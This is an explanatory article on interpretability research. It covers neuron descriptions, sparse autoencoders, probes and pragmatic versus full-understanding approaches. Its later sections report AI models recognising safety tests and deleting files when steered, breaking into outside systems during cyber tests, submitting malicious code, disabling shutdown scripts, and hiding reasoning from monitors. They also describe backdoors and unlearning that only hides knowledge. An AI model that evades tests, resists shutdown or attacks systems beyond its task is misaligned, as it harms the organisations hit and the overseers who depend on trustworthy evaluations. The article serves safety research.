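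The rise from 1.7% to 90% also doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different models, tools and standards, as DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) points out. Some of the difference comes from better tools and some from asking an easier question, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without applying one standard to both sets of neurons.

### Descriptions written by AI models

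A large model has too many neurons for people to describe by hand, so AI models now write most of the descriptions. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 mainly summarised text that activated a neuron. DeepTech reports that Cammarata's AI agents do more of a researcher's job. They propose a description of a neuron, look at the neurons connected to it, run experiments and search for counterexamples.

Goodfire's team checks the results with a blind test. One agent writes a description of a neuron. A second agent, which can't see the neuron or its activations, uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron and text on a similar subject that should not. In a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the text meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the text meant not to. The 76% covers only the descriptions that the team could evaluate. Two AI models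 can't pass this test merely by agreeing with each other, because the result depends on the neuron's real activation.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's more technical companion to the essay, used another set of tests on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- An AI judge with a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
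- AI models could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge only has to notice that a soup recipe is unrelated. A judge with that accuracy would also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right about 95% of both kinds of passage. The judge would then wrongly flag about 50 passages for each one it correctly found. The 11% error rate on similar text in Cammarata's test is more informative. The 73% is better evidence than either, since it measures how useful the description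 is to the model, but it comes from making up for the loss of a single neuron. Errors could build up if descriptions replaced every neuron at once.

All of these scores also depend on the text used in the test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this objection to both of Goodfire's publications. Descriptions that work on familiar text may fail in unfamiliar situations, and the main safety reason for looking inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in those situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, odd tokens that make models misbehave, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, the instructions that companies give their chatbots, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also proposes, as a baseline, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading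 the prompt does.

This objection limits what the scores mean, though it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong. The Goodfire paper itself discusses a neuron for Colorado that rarely also responds to tornadoes. A test without weather reports would give the description "Colorado" a perfect score.

### What neurons do to the output

A description that perfectly predicts when a neuron fires can still leave out what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for a research programme at Anthropic, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron makes the model more likely to say "John" in answer to two unrelated questions, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention the name John.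 The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, although it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

Each neuron adds a fixed set of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. To interpret these numbers, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026. The J-lens calculates how small changes at a middle layer affect what comes later and averages the results over many pieces of text. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to different layers. From this work they answer three common objections to studying neurons:

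| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to several unrelated things | It added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled |
| Layers represent the same concept in different ways | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| A fact is spread across many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to the fact |

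The last finding suggests how a model without superposition could store more facts than it has neurons. If each fact uses several neurons, and each of those neurons contributes to many related facts, there can be far more combinations than neurons.

The J-lens is an approximation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text that goes into its average contributes mostly noise. Their improved version sorts activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. A better lens might therefore change the 1% figure, although the experiments that switched neurons off don't depend on the lens in the same way.

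Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs at any one time. Their model is a "mixture of experts", which divides its neurons into groups and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of neurons in the chosen groups with the weakest activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. They had most of their influence when their activations were near the top or bottom 3% of their range.

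Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small percentage rise in the loss can represent a lot of training. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the remaining 0.3, or nearly a fifth. If each doubling of computing power cuts that remainder by a tenth, the model now performs like one trained with about a third as much. These figures are assumed, but they show why a 2.9% rise may not be negligible. It would still be a much smaller drop in performance than Bushnaq found with autoencoders. The two tests differ slightly, because Tigges and colleagues kept the real activations of the strongest neurons and showed that the rest matter little, while an autoencoder has to rebuild everything from its features.

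### Clear parts and an unclear whole

Many researchers were not persuaded that clear neurons make a network understandable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, collects some of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave the figure of less than 0.01% and said the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

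Hilton's figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, but the 6502 microprocessor shows how it could be compatible with Cammarata's. By the first measure, engineers could explain 100% of the chip's parts, yet Jonas and Kording could not work out from the activity of those parts how the chip processes information. Descriptions of a network's neurons may be more informative than descriptions of transistors, since "detects the fronts of cars" is closer to the behaviour people care about than "switches on when this wire has a voltage". But the neuron descriptions don't show how thousands of neurons combine.

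Small errors also add up over a long chain of steps. If an answer depends on ten steps, and researchers have a 90% chance of being right about each one, they have only about a 35% chance of being right about all ten. Real errors may cancel out or make no difference to the answer, so researchers have to test the whole chain as well as each step. DeepTech reports that Goodfire's agents have examined as many as 100,000 diagrams of how neurons influence one another, which is a start on this problem. It also reports that many questions remain about how neurons and other components together cause complex behaviour.

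Other researchers have found neurons inadequate as units of explanation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with combinations of neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in activity as possible. The combinations explained the network more completely and were easier to interpret. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neither neurons nor learned features are fully satisfactory units in the language models Gemma and Llama, so Cammarata could not attribute the problem only to old designs like those of AlexNet and InceptionV1. By the paper's standard, a good unit should accurately account for the model's activity and keep the same meaning across texts. *Do we need sparsity afterall* also reports that most neurons in the small model Gemma-2-2B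 respond to many unrelated things, and that looking at their activations alone usually reveals little.

Part of this disagreement is about method. Researchers who look only at what activates a neuron tend to find little order, while Goodfire and Anthropic's researchers also looked at what the neuron contributes and found more. Neurons can be useful either way. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, steer models and audit them for hidden behaviours. But even if neurons are good places to intervene, they may not be the best units for explaining how a model plans an essay or works through a proof.

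### Whether larger networks are harder to understand

Cammarata's results suggest that the individual parts of a larger network need not be harder to understand, even if the whole is. In his image networks, design affected how easy neurons were to understand far more than size did, and the extra neurons had narrower functions that were at least as easy to describe. Superposition also gives a reason to expect clearer neurons in a larger network that has no more features to store, because those features would need to overlap less.

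A complete account still gets longer as the number of parts grows. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They worked out how many neurons each model had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for four families of models without separate experts.

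| Family | Smallest and largest (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

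In every model family, larger models needed more neurons to process a token, but these made up a smaller share of their total neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number needed also grew more slowly than the number of parameters.

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse in this study if the count includes a group of neurons that Goodfire left untouched because every token passes through it. With that group included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the model's active neurons together, it could cut this to 12% without exceeding the same rise in loss.

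Even the smallest Gemma 3 model is too large for a person to follow in full. If each of its 14,000 neurons were described in 20 words, an account of how the model processes a single token would run to 280,000 words, about the length of three novels. For the largest model, it would run to 5.7 million words. Explaining one particular behaviour may require far fewer neurons, because most of those active on a token help with something else, such as grammar. But an overview of even a small language model requires some way to summarise its neurons in groups.

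Cammarata's image networks suggest one way to do this. If a small network has one neuron for cars where a large one has many, a reader could treat the large network's car neurons as a single unit and look at them individually only when the kind of car matters. This coarse-graining works only if the rest of the network responds in much the same way whichever car neuron is active. Researchers could test this by swapping one car neuron's activation for another's and measuring how much the later layers change.

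## What partial knowledge of a model's internals has been used for

Nobody can follow everything a large language model does, but researchers have used partial knowledge of models' internals to check safety tests, flag harmful requests, find hidden behaviours and trace a fault to its cause in the training data. The value of this knowledge depends partly on whether someone could have learned the same thing by reading what the model writes or testing what it does.

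### A model that recognised its safety tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant and learns from emails that a compliance scan will soon uncover its own wrongdoing. It can delete the files during a maintenance period without leaving a record. The model did nothing wrong in any of the scenarios, but in more than 80 of them it said the situation looked like a test.

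Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on the model, warns that the perfect score might not carry over to real use, because models that say they are in a test rarely do anything harmful. The simplest remedy is to discard every response that mentions a test, which doesn't require looking at the model's internals. But that would have left fewer than 20 scenarios, and it wouldn't help if the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

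The researchers therefore looked in the activations for signs that the model recognized the tests. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On several of the safety tests, the features whose activity grew most included those for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The activity of these features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

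Next, they tried to suppress the recognition by steering, which means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ten of their 14 vectors came from features of the sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and was (0.8, 0.3) at the last token of the first prompt and (0.2, 0.4) at the last token of the second. The difference, (0.6, −0.1), is a rough direction for "fictional rather than real". Subtracting a multiple of it at every token pushes the model towards treating its situation as real.

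All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios. Some also made it misbehave, though the effect varied between sets of tests.

| Tests | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
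| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering can also damage a model's reasoning, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with ten random features from the autoencoder. These reduced talk of tests less than the original vectors did and caused no misconduct in about 1,000 runs. The most effective vector's eight or nine bad responses are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its true effect may be somewhat smaller because it was the best of 14. The comparison is less exact for the vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers set their strength separately and gave the random features the same strength as the other autoencoder features.

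In the scenario about the compliance scan, the model normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it deleted them. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. Discarding the responses that mentioned a test could not have revealed this. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, so the steering may simply have made it less thoughtful.

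The case shows that the safety tests made the model look safer than it was, but it does not show that they were worthless. Even with steering, the final model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and over 40% of the ones about sabotage. In the scenarios about financial crime, the final model seldom mentioned being tested and still behaved well.

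The researchers did not understand how recognising a test led to better behaviour. They found no evidence that the model had a strategy to fool them, and suggested that recognition might just make the model's ethical principles more salient. The features they had identified also explained little of the ordinary variation in behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted bad responses only slightly better than chance.

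Despite this gap, knowing that suppressing recognition changed the result was enough to decide whether to take the perfect score at face value. The gap matters much more for predicting what the model will do in real use. The highest figure, 8% to 9%, is not an estimate of how often users would see misconduct, because the scenarios were artificial and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand.

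### How simple the successful method was

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda uses this case to argue that researchers can do something useful with a model's internals without a near-complete account of the model. He says that attempts at detailed reverse-engineering contributed essentially nothing here, while subtracting one prompt's activations from another's worked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument and adds that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite all the effort that had gone into sparse autoencoders.

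The case supports the claim that partial understanding was enough, but it is weaker evidence that the more elaborate tool, a sparse autoencoder, was useless. The researchers used the autoencoder to show that the model's internal signs of recognition had grown during training, and to get most of the vectors they tested. In a second experiment, another AI model held long conversations with Claude to look for bad behaviour. The feature for fake or suspicious content was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of misconduct. Another came from the prompt pair about fictional and real scenarios.

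Elsewhere in the talk, Nanda gives a more balanced view that fits these results better. He says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

The most obvious alternative that doesn't use internals is to write more realistic tests, which Anthropic concluded it needed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect this to get harder as models get better at spotting artificial situations. Steering doesn't require a convincing scenario, but researchers have to show that the change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's recognition of the test and not from a side effect.

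### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe labels a request harmful if the total is above a cutoff. Training it requires examples of harmful and harmless requests but no knowledge of what the numbers mean.

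The team expected the probe to do well on requests like those it had trained on. They thought the autoencoder's features might do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relied on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. To test this, they trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. The test set included jailbreaks that were not among the training prompts, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. It also included harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

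The team scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. One using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite.

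Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts, ranking about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between its features and the original probe.

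The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. A probe trained on that collection could have scored well partly by detecting question marks, and the team might not have noticed, because a probe's weights are hard to read. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the probe that outperformed the autoencoder was trained on data the autoencoder had helped correct. Smith and colleagues add that simpler methods might have found the same problems.

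Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features sometimes do better than probes on the original activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found this for classifiers that used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text. An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found the same for requests related to the misuse of biology. Taking the highest value helps when the evidence is scattered through a text. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from it, possibly because their model had already combined the evidence about harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's turn. The 2025 study also found that a task-specific prompt considerably improved ordinary probes, especially when there were few training examples.

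It isn't clear what the probe's success shows about understanding. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the results that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability, because nobody uses the meaning of its direction. Marks also thought that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have beaten the probe. In that case, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. Another participant pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the researchers' definition of "harmful", in which case a probe trained on the researchers' labels would find their concept and an autoencoder might find the model's instead.

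The team could flag requests knowing only that some weighted sum of the activations tracks harmful intent, without knowing how the model represents that intent or what it does with it. But both methods read the model's activations, so comparing them doesn't show how much better either would be than a filter that reads only the prompt's text.

### Using single neurons

Anthropic's November 2026 study of neurons compared methods that use a model's internals with methods that read only text. For each task, Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and estimates of what it adds to the output. This approach needs no labelled examples or further training, unlike a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

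The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore the better choice when good examples are already available. Neurons are more useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

Researchers can steer a model directly with the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. These vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. Using them requires some knowledge of what the neuron does, but not of how it interacts with thousands of others.

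Shone and Dunlap also looked for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Some models had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Others misbehaved in many situations after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They compared each neuron before and after this extra training and used the differences to identify the behaviour. Knowledge of the original model helped because the extra training tended to reuse neurons' existing functions.

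Backdoors show why examining a model's internals can be better than testing its behaviour. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who hasn't found the right one sees a normal model. Comparing the weights from before and after the extra training that added the backdoor doesn't require the trigger, but outside auditors may not have a copy of the earlier model. A behaviour that developed gradually during the original training would also offer no clean before-and-after comparison.

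The study's final application was "unlearning", further training that is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Developers often check it with multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that has forgotten the answers should score about 25% by guessing. But a model that still has the knowledge could also score 25% if the training only taught it to give bad answers on that subject.

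Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects extended beyond the training text seemed to work rather like backdoors triggered by the dangerous subject. This matters a great deal if anyone can download the weights, because someone who disables the trigger may get the knowledge back, though it may not matter if users can only send the model questions. The researchers could see that a low test score was poor evidence that the knowledge was gone without fully understanding how the models store facts.

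### Turning activations into text

Researchers can use probes and neurons to look only for things they have already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that writes a paragraph about whatever an activation contains. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

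The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions leave out a good deal. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. The team keeps them readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and by penalising large departures from that style.

In one of the team's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by ending the second with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and used the second copy to turn both versions back into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, the new line ended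 in "mouse", "house" or something similar, so the description had captured something that influenced the output. The other attempts failed, and some of the successes were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The tool was more useful for tracing a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from small clues that the user's first language was not English. In one case it seemed to treat the user as a likely Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. This led them to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

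Reading the model's answers would have revealed the problem but not its source. The researchers needed the descriptions only to work out where to look, so they didn't have to know which components detected the language or how. They could then confirm the explanation by reading the training examples, without relying on the tool.

The descriptions also contain false statements, which the team calls confabulations. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might say that the text mentions a particular king when it doesn't, possibly because naming the king helps the second copy reconstruct the general idea of the dynasty, so the false detail earns a reward. The researchers found that the overall theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated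 themes and check important conclusions by other means.

Anyone can catch a false statement about the text by reading it, but a statement that the model thinks it is in a test is much harder to check, because there is no independent record of what the model suspects. The team instead checked whether such descriptions appeared where they should. They were more common for safety tests than for real conversations, and became less common when the team made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something related to recognising a test, but it doesn't show that any particular description is right.

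The strongest comparison with other methods comes from an auditing exercise in which AI agents had to find the root cause of misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Agents with the tool did better than those with the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. That is an important advantage. According to Marks, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in an earlier version of the exercise, but outside auditors often can't search a company's training data. As with Shone and Dunlap's planted behaviours, though, the researchers knew in advance that there was something to find.

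### Investigating cybersecurity incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

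Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into such investigations. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced its decisions. A log of commands may not show either. A model that mistakes a real company for a simulation could type the same commands as one that recognises the company is real and attacks it anyway. The first might need only clearer information about its surroundings, while the second would need different training.

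Behavioural experiments can also help separate these explanations. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that this did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Mistaking the target for a simulation therefore can't easily explain all of the behaviour, and the institute could learn this without examining the model's activations.

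But a replay is itself a test, and the model may not treat the scenario as real. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and more often said that they were in a test, which could mean that they are safer or that they are better at recognising tests. To investigate this, researchers could use activations to check whether telling a model that the target is real changes its internal signs of suspicion. They could also suppress those signs, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the rate of attacks changes. Even then, a model's reasons in the replay may not match its reasons during the original incident.

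### Why finding nothing proves little

In most of these cases, researchers found a problem, but it is much harder to use the same tools to show that there are none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), "but failure to do so tells us little."

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The table shows how a search should change that estimate, depending on what share of hidden goals the tool detects and how often it raises a false alarm about a harmless model.

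| Hidden goals detected | False alarms | Chance of a hidden goal after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| 99% | 2% | 85% | 0.1% |

With the first tool, a warning raises the chance from 10% to 69%, so the tool is well worth using. The absence of a warning lowers the chance only to 6%, which is little reassurance. A warning from the second tool isn't strong evidence. When false alarms are common, an auditor needs to confirm the finding in another way, as the researchers did when they checked Opus 4.6's training data.

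Only the third tool could come close to ruling out a hidden goal, and nobody knows whether any real tool is that good. Researchers can measure how often a tool detects goals they planted, but a goal that arises by itself may look different inside the model. Anthropic found that none of the features that grew during Sonnet 4.5's training had to do with deception or secrecy, but rightly wrote that this did not conclusively rule out deception.

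Behavioural tests have the same weakness, so it helps to combine them with internal methods. If each method misses 60% of hidden goals and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 36%. Their failures may well be related, because a goal that is active too rarely to show up in testing may also be inactive when researchers examine the activations. But internal methods can catch some problems that behavioural tests are especially likely to miss, such as a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

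### Correlates and new models

A probe can also give the right answer by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest instead of anything the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem. The question marks in Google DeepMind's data are a simple example. A more serious one would be a lie detector trained on models that openly admit they are about to lie. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that such a detector could get an excellent score and still fail on a model that deceives people strategically.

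Steering can help tell a correlate from a cause. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one researcher reported that linear probes had classified text very well in earlier experiments, but steering along their directions didn't work. The difference between the two classes' average activations, which is much like Anthropic's prompt pairs but with more examples, worked well for both classification and steering. A correlate may be enough for a filter that only flags requests, as long as it keeps occurring with the thing it stands for, but changing the model's behaviour or explaining why it acted requires the cause.

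Results from one model may also not carry over to the next. Even two versions of Sonnet 4.5 responded differently to steering. The earlier version misbehaved considerably more when the researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, sometimes more than Sonnet 4. Many tools assume that models represent concepts as directions in their activations, and Henry notes that researchers will need other tools if that stops being true of much more capable models.

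The main alternative to examining a model's internals is reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers often monitor models this way, but it is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

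## Whether research should still aim at complete understanding

Anthropic's researchers traced the language fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data without needing to know how the whole model worked. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that the field should stop aiming at complete understanding. Others think partial knowledge won't be enough when models become more capable or try to mislead their testers. Hardly anyone wants to abandon either kind of work, so they mainly disagree about where most of the effort should go.

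### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in December 2025 that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully, partly because a model's behaviour often fits several explanations. A model that passes every safety test might be trustworthy, or it might be behaving well only until its developers release it. Gao compares testing behaviour to fixing a program with print statements, which each display only a value or two as the program runs and can together give the programmer a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect it, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

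Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. People who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on a new system. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who changes settings until a broken program runs and can't predict when it will break again. The Royal Navy made this kind of mistake when it replaced lemons with limes, though being able to test the juice would have been enough to prevent it. Gao's two arguments likewise support learning more about mechanisms, but they don't show that anyone has to learn everything.

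Gao has no rigorous definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can still measure progress towards it. In 2022 a team traced how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one of these circuits in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the older circuit came from an ordinary model and the newer ones from models built to be traced. The next goal is an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

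Tests of these circuits are still fairly weak. Researchers replace the activation of everything outside the circuit with its average over ordinary text, and check that the model can still do the task. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also checks the explanation of each part. If a neuron's activation is supposed to depend only on whether a quotation began with a single or double mark, researchers should be able to swap in its activation from any other text with the same opening mark without changing the model's answer. Gao says that the strictest measures anyone has thought of give every existing method a score of exactly zero.

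One reader replied that complete understanding is either impossible or a less ambitious goal than it sounds. No person could remember enough detail to answer every question about a large model. Someone could look up the details for one question at a time, but showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturned the answer would again require all the details. If a good but fallible argument is enough, the goal is not very different from what the less ambitious researchers want. Even fallible arguments are hard to make, because networks can partly compensate for a component that researchers switch off, and some attention heads work against the answer that others support.

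This is a convincing argument against complete understanding by a person, but it doesn't answer Gao's case for studying mechanisms. The same reader liked most of the projects Gao proposed, and thought many of them were more likely than other work to stay useful for very different AI systems.

### Working on problems that researchers can test

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, appeared in the same month as Gao's essay. It recommends that researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They would then choose a "proxy task", a related problem they can test on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to solving the real problem.

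Nanda's team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team kept reducing the reconstruction error but couldn't say how low it had to be, or what anyone could do with a lower one. It learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where its prediction that autoencoders would do better on unfamiliar prompts was wrong.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown.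 When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt settled the matter with less work than tracing a circuit would have taken. But the method works only if the written reasoning is informative, and it doesn't always carry over to other models. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

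Critics of this approach worry that it will crowd out discoveries nobody can plan. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that the critics might be right, and want some of the field to do open-ended research. They expect curiosity to attract plenty of people to it anyway, and advise researchers who follow their curiosity to stop after a set period, often two weeks, and ask whether they have found anything they can test. Newton and Darwin are also selective examples, since they leave out the open-ended projects that led nowhere.

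Nanda and colleagues say this approach does amount to giving up "in a strictly technical sense," since they no longer aim to reverse-engineer a whole network. They don't think making AGI safe requires doing so.

### Better scores without better understanding

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that task-driven research can end up achieving neither of its aims. It imagines judging research in two ways, by what researchers learn about a model and by how much a method improves a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Methods that use a model's internals take extra work but have to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. Research that loses this competition also loses support, even if it taught people something about the model, so over time only improvement on the chosen measure counts as progress.

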